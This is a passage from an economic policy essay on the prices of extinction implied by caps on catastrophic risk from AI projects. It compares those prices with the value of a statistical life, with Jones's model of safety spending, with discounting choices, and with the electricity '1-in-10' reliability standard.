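A limit that holds only on average is much less acceptable for a decision that a government makes once. Shen and colleagues note that economists typically justify such a limit by assuming a large number of identical people. If a government made a thousand similar small decisions by coin toss, about half would come up heads, and the average would describe the outcome well. With a single AI project, either result of the toss leaves the government with an option it would not have chosen under its cap. If the coin comes up heads, the world faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction, twice the cap. If it comes up tails, the government does nothing, even though the cap allows the modest project, which would bring $10 trillion.

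Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, call this type of arrangement an ex-ante lottery because people commit to a plan before the draw. The plan is the best one available beforehand, but the action it leads to is often not the best once the result is known. In one case of their example, an employer must offer a risk-loving worker a contract that the worker values at 0.8 or more, and the worker values any payment at its square. A certain payment would have to be about 0.89, but an 80 per cent chance of a payment of 1 costs the employer 0.8 on average. The worker gets nothing one time in five, so the worker has to agree before the draw and keep to the agreement afterwards.

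A government would find it hard to keep to such an agreement. If the coin lands heads, an official who believes in the cap still has a strong reason to stop the project. If it lands tails, the developer can apply again next year, and a second toss would raise the overall chance of approval to 75 per cent and the probability of extinction to 0.75 per cent, well above the cap.

Researchers who design automated decisions have similar worries. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says that flipping a coin may be an inappropriate way to choose a patient's treatment. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) also cites medicine as a field where people prefer an inferior fixed policy to the best randomised one, and in some of its test problems the fixed policies did substantially worse. *Deterministic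 Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) provides some experimental support for the worry. It simulated a simple system with a limit on average damage. The best policy met the limit by choosing between actions at random, and the damage varied widely from run to run. A second policy, which had to respect its limit with certainty, did the same damage every time. A policy that satisfies an average limit can therefore perform very poorly on safety when deployed.

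Lotteries have a reasonable defence. Governments already use random audits, and some allocate places on public programmes by lot. The ambitious project is also a gamble, and someone who cares only about today's probability of extinction has no reason to mind whether the uncertainty comes from a coin or from the AI system. Whether the coin toss complies depends on what the cap covers. It complies if the cap applies to the government's whole procedure, but breaks the cap half the time if the cap applies to each system the government licenses, which seems the more natural reading for a regulator.

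A safety test could replace the coin, with the government approving the ambitious project only if its score passes a threshold. Nobody knows the score in advance, so the government can set any overall chance of approval by moving the threshold. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, describe results of this kind, which go back to work on wireless networks in 2008. They consider it unlikely that capped and priced problems agree exactly in ordinary problems without convexity. Under some further conditions, the two do agree if the policy can respond to a random observation and no single value of that observation has a positive probability. A test is better than a coin because a good score should also indicate a lower risk. But the overall probability still counts the cases where the government refuses the project, at zero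 risk, so the system it approves may carry a risk above 0.5 per cent.

### What a ban reveals

Suppose the hypothetical government can only approve the ambitious project or do nothing, and it bans the project. This implies that it prices extinction at $20 quadrillion or more ($200 trillion divided by 1 per cent). The ban gives no upper bound, because a government with a price of $21 quadrillion would also ban the project, and so would one unwilling to risk extinction for any sum. Similarly, an approval would give only an upper bound. The original price range had both a lower and an upper bound because the government rejected both a safer option and a riskier one.

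The lower bound also depends on how likely the government thinks extinction is. If it thinks the ambitious project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the same ban shows only that the price it puts on extinction is at least $2 quadrillion. Support for a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders proposed, is therefore weak evidence that someone puts an unusually high value on human survival, because they may have an ordinary valuation and a high estimate of the risk.

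### The same cap with different options

A government that keeps the same cap for many years can make decisions that imply contradictory prices for extinction. Suppose the cap is 0.5 per cent and the only alternative to each project is to do nothing. This year the government approves a project with a 0.4 per cent risk and an expected benefit of $4 trillion, which implies a price of at most $1 quadrillion. Next year it refuses one with a 0.6 per cent risk and an expected benefit of $600 trillion, which implies a price of at least $100 quadrillion. Both decisions apply the cap correctly, but no single price is consistent with both.

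The price also moves when an option the government rejects becomes more attractive, even if nothing about extinction changes. In the first hypothetical case, with the modest project worth $100 trillion, suppose engineers find new uses for the ambitious system and its expected benefit rises to $600 trillion. The cap still leads to the modest project, but the lowest price consistent with that choice rises from $11.1 quadrillion to $55.6 quadrillion. At an ambitious benefit of $1,000 trillion, the range narrows to a single price of $100 quadrillion. Above that benefit, no price is consistent with the choice.

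An official who uses an expected-value rule and a fixed price of $50 quadrillion for a catastrophe would behave differently from the government with the cap. Both approve the modest project at first, but once the ambitious project's benefit passes $550 trillion, the official switches to it and accepts ten times the risk at the same price.

On the two smooth frontiers, the accepted risk changes gradually. Suppose an official's price leads to a risk of 1 per cent on each, and the benefits then double at every level of risk. If the price stays the same, the accepted risk rises to about 1.7 per cent on the levelling frontier and 4 per cent on the square-root frontier. If a government instead kept the cap at 1 per cent, its implied price would double on both.

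The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who presents a fixed cap as a fixed valuation of human life. But if the accepted risk can rise with the expected benefits, a developer can get permission for more risk by promising larger benefits, and officials will find those promises hard to check. Under a fixed cap, such promises don't change the limit.

A fixed cap may also rule out every option, including doing nothing, because another country might go ahead with a dangerous project of its own. Suppose this rival project creates a 0.7 per cent risk if the government does nothing. A domestic project worth $1 trillion would cut the total risk to 0.6 per cent, and another worth $200 trillion would cut it to 0.61 per cent. All three options exceed the 0.5 per cent cap, so the cap provides no basis for choosing among them.

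Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, recommends a rule called lexicographic safety first for farmers who may have no technique that is safe enough. If some techniques meet the limit, the farmer picks the most profitable of them, and if none does, the least risky. In the AI case, the government would approve the $1 trillion project and give up $199 trillion to avoid 0.01 percentage points of risk, at an implied price of at least $2 quintillion. If its cap were 0.65 per cent, both projects would be safe enough and it would choose the $200 trillion one. No finite price matches this rule for every list of options, because the rule puts the smallest cut in risk ahead of any benefit when every option exceeds the cap, but ignores differences in risk among options that meet it.

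### Several developers under equal caps

Equal caps can also imply different prices at the same moment. Suppose a regulator limits each of two AI developers to a 0.5 per cent chance of causing extinction. Loosening the first developer's cap by 0.1 percentage points would add $50 trillion of expected benefit, and loosening the second's by the same amount would add $5 trillion. These hypothetical figures imply prices of extinction of $50 quadrillion and $5 quadrillion.

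The regulator can do better by moving 0.1 percentage points of allowance from the second developer to the first. If tightening the second cap costs as much as loosening it would gain, the world loses $5 trillion from the second cap and gains $50 trillion from the first, for a net gain of $45 trillion. The two risks still add up to 1 per cent. Economists have measured similar differences between existing safety regulations, where the same money could save more lives if spent differently.

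As with the robot's steps, adding the two risks slightly overstates the total. If they are independent, moving the allowance raises the true total by one in a million, from 0.9975 to 0.9976 per cent. Even at the higher price, that increase costs only $50 billion.

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, designed a procedure for dividing a total risk limit among several machines. In one example, two unmanned aircraft fight a forest fire, one dropping water and the other watching the fire. The chance of losing either must stay below a limit such as 0.1 per cent. Both work better at low altitude, where flying is more dangerous, but the water tanker gains more from flying low. The best plan therefore lets the tanker fly low and keeps the other aircraft high, rather than splitting the risk equally, which would waste part of the allowance.

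To find this division, a coordinator announces a price of risk, and each machine calculates how much risk it would take at that price. The coordinator then adjusts the price, much as in Patil and colleagues' procedure, until the total demand for risk equals the limit. Applied to AI developers, this process would move allowance towards the first developer until the two prices were equal or the second developer had no allowance left.

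The process settles only if demand changes continuously with the price. Ono and Williams expect that it usually will, but it does not when each developer has a single large project. Suppose two developers can each either do nothing or run a copy of the ambitious project, and total risk is capped at 1 per cent. At prices below $20 quadrillion both want to go ahead, which would bring the total risk to 2 per cent, and at higher prices neither does. The regulator can still approve one of them, but the price does not determine which.

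This problem would be less serious if there were many small projects. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) relates its results to the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which states roughly that the gaps and dents in an average of irregular sets of options become smaller as the number of sets grows. Suppose the ambitious project were split into 1,000 separate projects, each with an expected benefit of $200 billion and a risk of 0.001 per cent. Under a total cap of 0.5 per cent, a regulator could approve 500 of them and obtain $100 trillion, the same as from the coin toss, without randomizing. If the cap didn't allow a whole number of projects, the regulator would lose at most one project's benefit. Frontier AI is closer to the opposite case, with a few companies and very large training runs.

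A small number of developers also makes a market for risk easier to manipulate. The machines in Ono and Williams's procedure take the price as given and report their demand accurately. An AI company would want to exaggerate its project's benefit, and would base its bids on its profits, which could be far from the benefit to everyone else. The procedure also assumes that one machine's plan does not restrict another's. If the regulator moves allowance from the second developer to the first, the second may cut back on safety testing to keep up. Its risk then rises even though its allowance has shrunk, and the total is no longer 1 per cent.

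## Calculating the price a cap implies

To turn a cap into a price, an analyst lists the options and estimates the benefit and probability of catastrophe for each. The analyst then finds the option whose probability is just above the cap and calculates how large the loss from a catastrophe would have to be for choosing that option to make no difference to expected value.

Suppose a regulator with a 1 per cent cap on extinction risk receives applications for four AI projects, and can approve or refuse each one separately. Each would bring $1 quadrillion ($1,000 trillion) if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Their risks of extinction are 0.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 3 per cent. All these figures are hypothetical, including the $1 quadrillion benefit wherever it appears below. The cap forbids the last two projects, though the third exceeds it by only 0.1 percentage points.

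Let B be the benefit if humanity survives, p the probability of extinction, and L the loss that extinction would cause on top of the lost benefit. Approving a project is worth

(1 − p)B − pL

and refusing it is worth zero. An expected-value rule is therefore indifferent when

L = B(1 − p)/p.

For the project at 1.1 per cent, L is about $90 quadrillion, so the refusal makes sense only if extinction would cost at least that much. The refusal at 3 per cent adds no information, because it requires a loss of only $32 quadrillion. Approving the project at 0.7 per cent makes sense only if the loss is at most $142 quadrillion. The price is therefore between $90 quadrillion and $142 quadrillion, and this range narrows as the regulator decides on projects closer to the cap. For a project with a risk of exactly c, a single figure remains:

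L = B(1 − c)/c.

The expected benefit of that project is (1 − c)B, so the formula divides the expected benefit by the cap. With a benefit of $1 quadrillion and a cap of 1 per cent, the formula gives $99 quadrillion, or about $12 million for each of the 8.2 billion people alive.

| Cap (hypothetical benefit of $1 quadrillion) | Implied price of extinction | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $99 quadrillion | $12 million |
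| One in 10,000 | $10 quintillion | $1.2 billion |
| One in a million | $1 sextillion | $122 billion |
| One in 100 million | $100 sextillion | $12 trillion |

A quintillion is a thousand quadrillion, and a sextillion is a million quadrillion. For each person, the last figure in the table comes to about an eighth of the world's entire annual output.

The project's gains, shared equally, would come to about $122,000 per person. Each person gives up that amount to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying with everyone else under a 1 per cent cap, or a one-in-a-million chance under a one-in-a-million cap. The sacrifice hardly changes from row to row, but the risk it removes is 10,000 times smaller under the second cap, so the price per person is about 10,000 times higher.

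### The same cap on a small project

The implied price also rises in proportion to the benefit, so a very strict cap on a small project can imply an ordinary price. Around 2000, physicists examined whether Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, might produce exotic matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated a chance below two in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, and called this a safe and stringent bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that a risk at that bound would still mean 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people.

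At $10 million a life, those 120 deaths would cost $1.2 billion. If the collider's results were worth a hypothetical $1 billion, a cap of two in 100 million would imply a price of $50 quadrillion, or about $8 million a person. The same cap on the $1 quadrillion AI project would imply a total price a million times higher.

Kent wanted a much stricter limit, arguing that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of at most about one in a quadrillion per year, even if future generations were given no weight. If the hypothetical $1 billion arrived evenly over ten years, that limit would imply a price of about $17 trillion per person. A regulator who faithfully copies another field's standards can therefore set a price far above anything people pay for their own safety.

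### Comparison with the value of a statistical life

US agencies that write safety rules routinely use a VSL of around $10 million, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adopts that figure for extinction. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to $82 quadrillion. An expected-value rule with this price would approve the $1 quadrillion project at any risk below its break-even probability, B/(B + L), which is about 1.2 per cent. A 1 per cent cap is therefore only slightly stricter than the VSL justifies. A cap of one in a million implies a price per life about 12,000 times the VSL.

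The $10 million figure is a little low for the United States. The current update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million per life, the worldwide total would be $116 quadrillion and the break-even probability about 0.85 per cent, so the 1 per cent cap would be slightly too lenient.

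A US figure may be too high for the world as a whole, because people with more money pay more to reduce their risks. The department updates its figure every year for changes in American real incomes as well as prices. Annual output per person is about $12,000 worldwide and about $86,000 in the United States. If the VSL varied in proportion to income, which is a rough assumption, $10 million in the United States would correspond to about $1.4 million for the average person in the world. The total would fall to around $12 quadrillion, and the break-even probability for the $1 quadrillion project would rise to about 8 per cent.

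Many people would object that this puts a lower price on a poorer person's life. A government can avoid that by using one figure for everybody, but it should then adjust the benefits too, since an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

A VSL is also hard to apply to large risks, because it describes how people treat small ones. US Coast Guard guidance gives the example of paying $132 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, which matches a VSL of $13.2 million. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death would cost $132,000, which is more than most people could pay. The VSL is probably more reliable for a cap of one in a million, because the risk is a familiar size, even though the forgone benefit is far larger than any in the studies.

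Some charitable funders have priced extinction more directly, and their figures are much lower. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reports that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or about $24,000 for each person alive. At that value, each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $20 billion. He tentatively suggests that funders should rarely pay more than about $3 billion for the same reduction.

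These funders had a limited budget, so they compared each grant with the cheapest other way of doing good. NunoSempere uses about $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through global health work, and a charity that can save lives at that cost should not pay $10 million for one. But $200 trillion gives absurd results as a measure of the loss from extinction, because it would make the $1 quadrillion project worth approving at any risk of extinction below 83 per cent.

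### Jones on spending against extinction

Jones had previously studied how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In the 2025 paper he assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) while limiting the spread of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

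In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending during one period. Extinction may happen once, at the end of that period, and more spending makes it less likely. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of current consumption. Jones divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 a year to get a v of about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so people should spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

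The full calibration assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated. The calibration gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk or the VSL were half as large, the share would be 8.3 per cent. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present population, it would rise to 29.5 per cent.

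Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the main assumptions, such as an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a VSL between $5 million and $15 million. The average share was 8.1 per cent of GDP. The share was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third it was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact number. His modelling suggests at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

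The baseline result seems too high for the VSL that Jones uses. If removing the whole 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 a person, that is $10,000 a year over ten years, or about 12 per cent of GDP per person ($85,000). Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, and it removes only a third of the risk. Ten years of this spending would cost about $134,000 a person, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

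The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes spending look about a tenth as expensive as it is. If both were measured in years, spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar would buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best baseline spending would be zero.

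With the other assumptions unchanged, some spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.5 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the corrected arithmetic would still support spending several per cent of GDP a year. Large spending can therefore be justified without counting future generations, but only if the risk is higher than the 1 per cent that Jones presents as sufficient.

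Counting one future generation falls far short of justifying a strict cap. It triples Jones's value of life, which would lower the break-even probability of the $1 quadrillion project from 1.2 to about 0.4 per cent. At $10 million a life, a cap of one in a million on the same project would be justified only if extinction meant the loss of about 100 trillion lives.

### Annual caps and one-off caps

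Mismatched units can distort the price of a cap in the same way. Other industries set limits per activity or period. The American aviation standard applies to each flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a British nuclear standard under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A cap on AI risk needs a similar unit, and an analyst has to measure the benefit over the same period.

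Suppose the $1 quadrillion arrives evenly over a century, and the cap is one in a million per year. Dividing the annual benefit of $10 trillion by one in a million gives a price of $10 quintillion, or $1.2 billion per person. Dividing the whole century's benefit by the one-year cap would overstate the price a hundredfold, at $122 billion per person. A century at the annual limit adds up to a risk of about one in 10,000, and the table above gives the same $1.2 billion for a cap of one in 10,000.

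Stuart Russell has supplied both a cap and a benefit. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) considers general-purpose AI that raises everyone on Earth to a respectable American standard of living, which he sets at the 88th percentile. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He values the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion today, using a discount rate of 5 per cent.

The lenient end of his proposed limit on extinction risk is one in 100 million per year. Because the limit is annual, the matching benefit is the $674 trillion of extra income each year, which gives a price of about $8 trillion per person. Using the $13.5 quadrillion total instead would give about $165 trillion per person, which is 20 times too high. The lower price is still about 800,000 times a VSL of $10 million.

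### Discounting

Discounting reduces the value of benefits that arrive later, and so reduces the price a cap implies. Russell's $13.5 quadrillion is the value if the whole gain arrives at once. If it takes 20 years to phase in, he puts the value at $6.8 quadrillion. Under a one-off cap of 1 per cent, the implied price would then fall from about $163 million to $82 million a person. With a discount rate of 2 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the immediate gain would be worth about $34 quadrillion, and the price would be two and a half times as high.

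A low discount rate also increases the value of the future that extinction would destroy. An analyst who applies a low rate to AI's benefits but compares the result with a VSL that covers only living people will make the cap look stricter than it is. The same rate should apply to AI's benefits and to the losses from extinction.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar calculation to show how much the rate matters. It considers a one-year pause in all science, which would delay new medicine and income growth but also delay the time when people can engineer deadly pandemics. The paper fixes the annual extinction risk from such pandemics and calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for the pause to break even. The unit of value is one year of wellbeing for everyone alive today.

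In the paper's more realistic model of health, a risk of one in 625,000 a year would require the future to be worth about 19,000 of these units. A future with a constant population and slow income growth would reach that value only at a discount rate of about 0.05 per cent a year. US government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1 per cent for the very long run.

Economists disagree about whether to discount future lives at all. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, accepts rates of 3 to 5 per cent for income but objects to applying them to lives. At 5 per cent, one person alive today would matter more than eight billion people living 500 years from now. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still discount the future for the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, but that chance would normally justify a much lower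 rate.

### One project or the whole industry

The benefit also has to cover the same projects as the cap. Suppose the $1 quadrillion is the benefit of the whole AI industry, made up of ten equal projects. If the cap of one in a million applies to each project, the benefit to use is one project's $100 trillion, and the price is about $12 billion a person. If the cap applies to the industry as a whole, the price is $122 billion a person.

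AI companies have made this harder by measuring marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies use different baselines and that the baselines shift, so the total risk across the industry could rise undetected. Suppose each new model is allowed to add one in a million to the risk from existing models. After 50 releases, the total could be one in 20,000, although every release met its cap and nobody decided that the total was acceptable. The price per project would look extremely high throughout.

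### Errors in the probability estimate

A regulator applies a cap to an estimate of the risk, because nobody can observe the risk itself. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, a cap of one in a million allows projects with a true risk of up to one in 100,000, and the implied price falls from $122 billion to about $12 billion a person.

The error does not have to be likely to have this effect. Suppose a developer estimates a risk of one in a million, and the regulator is 99 per cent sure that the analysis is sound. If the analysis is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then

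0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the small chance that the analysis is wrong. At a cap of 1 per cent, the same doubt would hardly matter, so the extreme prices in the lower rows of the table are also the least trustworthy. A regulator who wanted to enforce one in a million would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the analysis, even for a project that appeared to have no risk at all.

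The collider debate had this weakness. A second group of physicists offered upper bounds between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions. Kent pointed out that neither group said how confident anyone should be in its assumptions, and he doubted that the bounds meant much without that information. The physicists had separate theoretical reasons to think the danger did not exist, but those reasons did not yield a probability.

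Risk figures can also be too high. Kent stresses that the physicists' figures were upper bounds and that the true risk could have been far lower. If a regulator compares the cap with an upper bound that is 100 times the best estimate, the effective cap is 100 times stricter than the stated one, and the implied price is 100 times higher. This may be sensible caution, but the price calculation should include that factor.

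Estimates for the same danger can differ by more than either of these factors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes its figure of one in 625,000 from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Answers from specialists in the relevant fields imply a risk of about one in 4,375 a year, roughly 140 times higher. With the specialists' figure, the break-even value of the future falls from about 19,000 years of present wellbeing to 95. It falls more than 140-fold because the specialists also expected more deaths from pandemics short of extinction, which reduces the benefit of science.

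### A catastrophe that kills one person in ten

The calculation for mass death is similar, except that some people survive and may still enjoy the benefit. Suppose the catastrophe kills 10 per cent of the population, or 820 million people. If it also destroys the whole benefit of the project, a 1 per cent cap still implies a total price of $99 quadrillion, but the price per death rises to about $121 million because fewer people die. If the survivors receive the benefit in full, the total price is B/c, or $100 quadrillion, and the price per death is about $122 million.

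Either way, the price per death is about ten times as high as for extinction under the same cap. With a cap of one in a million, it is about $1.2 trillion. To keep the price per death at $12 million, the regulator would have to accept about a 10 per cent chance of the smaller catastrophe. Both caps would then allow 82 million expected deaths, and a VSL calculation includes only those deaths. Someone who gives weight to future generations would want the two caps to differ by more than a factor of ten.

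Koessler and colleagues describe the F/N diagrams that regulators in other industries use to show this relationship. These diagrams plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold each time the deaths rise tenfold, the price per death stays roughly the same for a given benefit. If the permitted frequency falls faster, a death in a large disaster has a higher price than a death in a small one.

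A single cap might instead cover every event that kills at least 10 per cent of people, including extinction. The price per death then depends on what share of these events would kill everyone. If one in ten caused extinction and the rest killed exactly 10 per cent of people, the average event would kill about 1.6 billion. Under a 1 per cent cap, the price would be about $64 million per death if the benefit were lost whenever such an event occurred.

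## Implied prices in electricity, safety regulation and climate policy

Analysts in several other fields have calculated the price implied by a limit, and some could then compare it with what people would pay. Electricity is the clearest case because power cuts happen often enough for customers to know roughly what one costs them.

### One shortage in ten years

When demand on a power grid exceeds what its generators and neighbouring grids can supply, the operator has to cut off some customers to protect the rest. North American grid planners generally aim for this to happen no more than once in ten years, a rule known as "1-in-10". *The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences into Electricity Markets* (Felder, 2024) reports that every US market operator except the one in Texas enforces a capacity requirement based on modelling of such shortfalls.

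The rule's origin is obscure. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, traced it to articles from the 1940s. The only justification they found was that the rule roughly matched the service customers were used to.

Electricity planners disagree about what the one-in-ten-years standard means. Most read it as one shortage event in ten years, but some read it as one day (24 hours) of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. Carden and colleagues simulated a system with about 40,000 megawatts of capacity under both readings. The one-event reading required a reserve margin (capacity beyond expected peak demand) of 14.5 per cent and left about 0.3 hours of shortage a year. The one-day reading required a margin of 10 per cent.

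If a planner adds one megawatt of capacity to a grid that expects h hours of shortage a year, the operator can keep one more megawatt of demand connected in each of those hours, which saves h megawatt-hours a year. The value of lost load is the cost to customers of a megawatt-hour they wanted and didn't get. If the added megawatt costs F dollars a year, it pays for itself only when the value of lost load is at least F/h, which is the implied price. Hogan (2007), in *Electricity Resource Adequacy*, gives the same relation in terms of shortage hours, where the best number of hours equals the yearly cost of a peaking plant divided by the value of lost load.

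With a hypothetical cost of $100,000 per megawatt per year and 0.3 hours of shortage a year, the implied price is about $333,000 per megawatt-hour. The table also gives prices for the other reading of the rule and for the $65,000 cost that Hogan uses for a peaking plant.

| Reading of 1-in-10 | Shortage hours a year | Price per megawatt-hour if capacity costs $65,000 | Price per megawatt-hour if capacity costs $100,000 |
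|---|---|---|---|
| One day in ten years | 2.4 | $27,000 | $42,000 |
| One event in ten years | 0.3 | $217,000 | $333,000 |

Hogan gives order-of-magnitude estimates of around $1,000 per megawatt-hour for the typical cap on market prices, $10,000 for the value of lost load, and $100,000 for the value implied by the reliability standard.

### What customers would pay

In 2024 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had the consulting firm Brattle survey customers about the cost of hypothetical power cuts. ERCOT's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* gives an average of $35,685 per megawatt-hour for an unannounced one-hour cut on a weekday afternoon. The price of $333,000 is more than nine times that. But the one-day reading of the old rule of thumb gives $27,000 or $42,000, so on that reading the rule is about right.

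The survey figure averages customers with very different costs. Households put the cost of a one-hour power cut at $3,964 per megawatt-hour, larger businesses at $22,721 and small businesses at $666,907. A small business loses a moderate sum in each power cut, but it uses so little electricity that its loss per megawatt-hour is very high. The rule's implied price of $333,000 is about 84 times the household figure but below the small-business figure, so the rule is too strict for households and too lenient for small businesses. Felder proposes letting customers opt out of some or all of the capacity requirement, based on their own estimates of what an outage costs them.

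The cost per megawatt-hour also falls as the cut gets longer, to $21,326 for two hours and $13,340 for four. In Carden and colleagues' simulation, a typical shortage would last about three hours (0.3 hours a year divided by 0.1 events a year). If the same customers lost power for all three hours, the value to compare with $333,000 would be between the two-hour and four-hour figures. If the operator rotated the cuts so that nobody went without power for more than an hour, $35,685 would be the better comparison.

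Staff at the Texas utility commission wanted to give less weight to the small-business answers and recommended $30,000. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the commissioners adopted the higher figure on 29 August 2024 for use in planning studies. One commissioner said the difference wouldn't have a huge impact. Leaving out customers connected directly to the transmission network, who are less likely to be cut off, would have made a bigger difference, raising the average to $61,394.

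Estimates for other places are lower, though they come from different methods. The SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM* (2023) reports a maximum of €18,123 for the Irish market, based on surveys about a one-hour cut at midday in winter. The operator of the Midwestern grid had been using $3,500, and according to RTO Insider's *MISO Wants $10K VOLL, a Nearly Threefold Increase*, the operator's own analysis supported $10,000. All of these are far below the price implied by one event in ten years.

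### Capacity that does more than prevent blackouts

At the Texas value, an extra megawatt that prevents 0.3 megawatt-hours of lost supply saves customers about $10,700 a year. If the megawatt costs $100,000, the other $89,300 looks like waste in this simple calculation.

Carden and colleagues think this calculation leaves out most of the benefits of reserve capacity. A grid that is nearly short of power has to run its oldest plants and buy emergency power from neighbours at very high prices, and extra capacity reduces both costs. In the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, operators cut off only about 8,000 megawatt-hours of demand. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, that is $80 million, but estimates of the crisis's total cost were around $50 billion.

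In their simulated system, the cheapest reserve margin was 9 per cent when they counted only the cost of peaking capacity and the value of lost load, and 12 per cent when they included the other costs of scarcity. Changing the value of lost load by $5,000 changed the result by only about half a percentage point. The 12 per cent margin lies between the margins required by the two readings of 1-in-10, so one reading requires too little reserve for this system and the other too much, at least for customers who don't mind risk. Customers who want insurance against a very expensive year would prefer a larger margin.

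The implied price should therefore be based on the cost of capacity minus its other savings. If those savings were a hypothetical $80,000 a year, the remaining cost would be $20,000 and the implied price would fall from $333,000 to about $67,000.

The cost of capacity may also be lower than the official estimate. Wilson (2016), in *“Missing Money” Revisited*, found that over several years, capacity auctions in PJM, the large mid-Atlantic grid, produced a reserve about four percentage points above the target, at prices well below the official estimate of what a new plant needed to be paid. An analyst who used that estimate would overstate what customers were paying for reliability.

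Auctions can also reveal the price directly. Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, suggests publishing what the auction price would have been under a higher or lower capacity requirement, and calls the result a "shadow price". This shadow price is the slope of a frontier, calculated from real bids.

### How planners responded

American planners have mostly kept the 1-in-10 rule. Brattle's *Midwest ISO's Resource Adequacy Construct* (2010) found that neither the Midwestern operator nor the regional reliability bodies had done enough to check whether the rule was economically efficient. Stenclik wrote in 2024 that many regions adopt the threshold "without clear justification", mainly because others use it. In 2026, the Washington Attorney General's *Motion to Intervene, Request for Rehearing, and Motion for Stay* still treated it as the benchmark and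 gave both of its meanings without choosing between them.

Wilson suggests that incentives explain the high target. PJM takes the blame for outages but doesn't pay for the capacity, and generators gain from it. He was writing for an association of public utilities, which do pay, but the incentive he describes is real. He accepts that reliability should come before cost for the transmission network, because a failure there can black out a whole region. A shortage of generation usually leads to small, controlled power cuts, and he thinks planners should weigh those against the cost of preventing them.

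European countries start with a price and use it to calculate the standard. They divide the estimated yearly cost of a new plant by the estimated value of lost load to get the permitted hours of shortage. Stenclik reproduces a British government table in which the result ranges from 0.9 to 6.43 hours a year, depending on the estimates, and the standards he lists for European countries range from 1 to 15 hours. With the Texas survey value and a yearly plant cost of $100,000, the result would be 2.8 hours.

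Several American regions have been considering changes, mostly to what they measure. A limit on the number of outages counts a short local outage the same as a long regional one, so Stenclik recommends adding a limit on the expected amount of unsupplied energy. Texas was considering several limits together, and PJM and the Midwestern operator were looking at the energy measure. These changes would tie the limit more closely to the harm, but they wouldn't by themselves balance harm against cost.

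### The cost per life saved

Safety regulators make enough decisions for an analyst to estimate the implied price statistically. *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) examines US Environmental Protection Agency decisions on carcinogens between 1975 and 1989. The agency decided whether to ban particular pesticides and asbestos products one use at a time. Each decision came with estimates of how much a ban would cost and how many cancer cases it would avoid.

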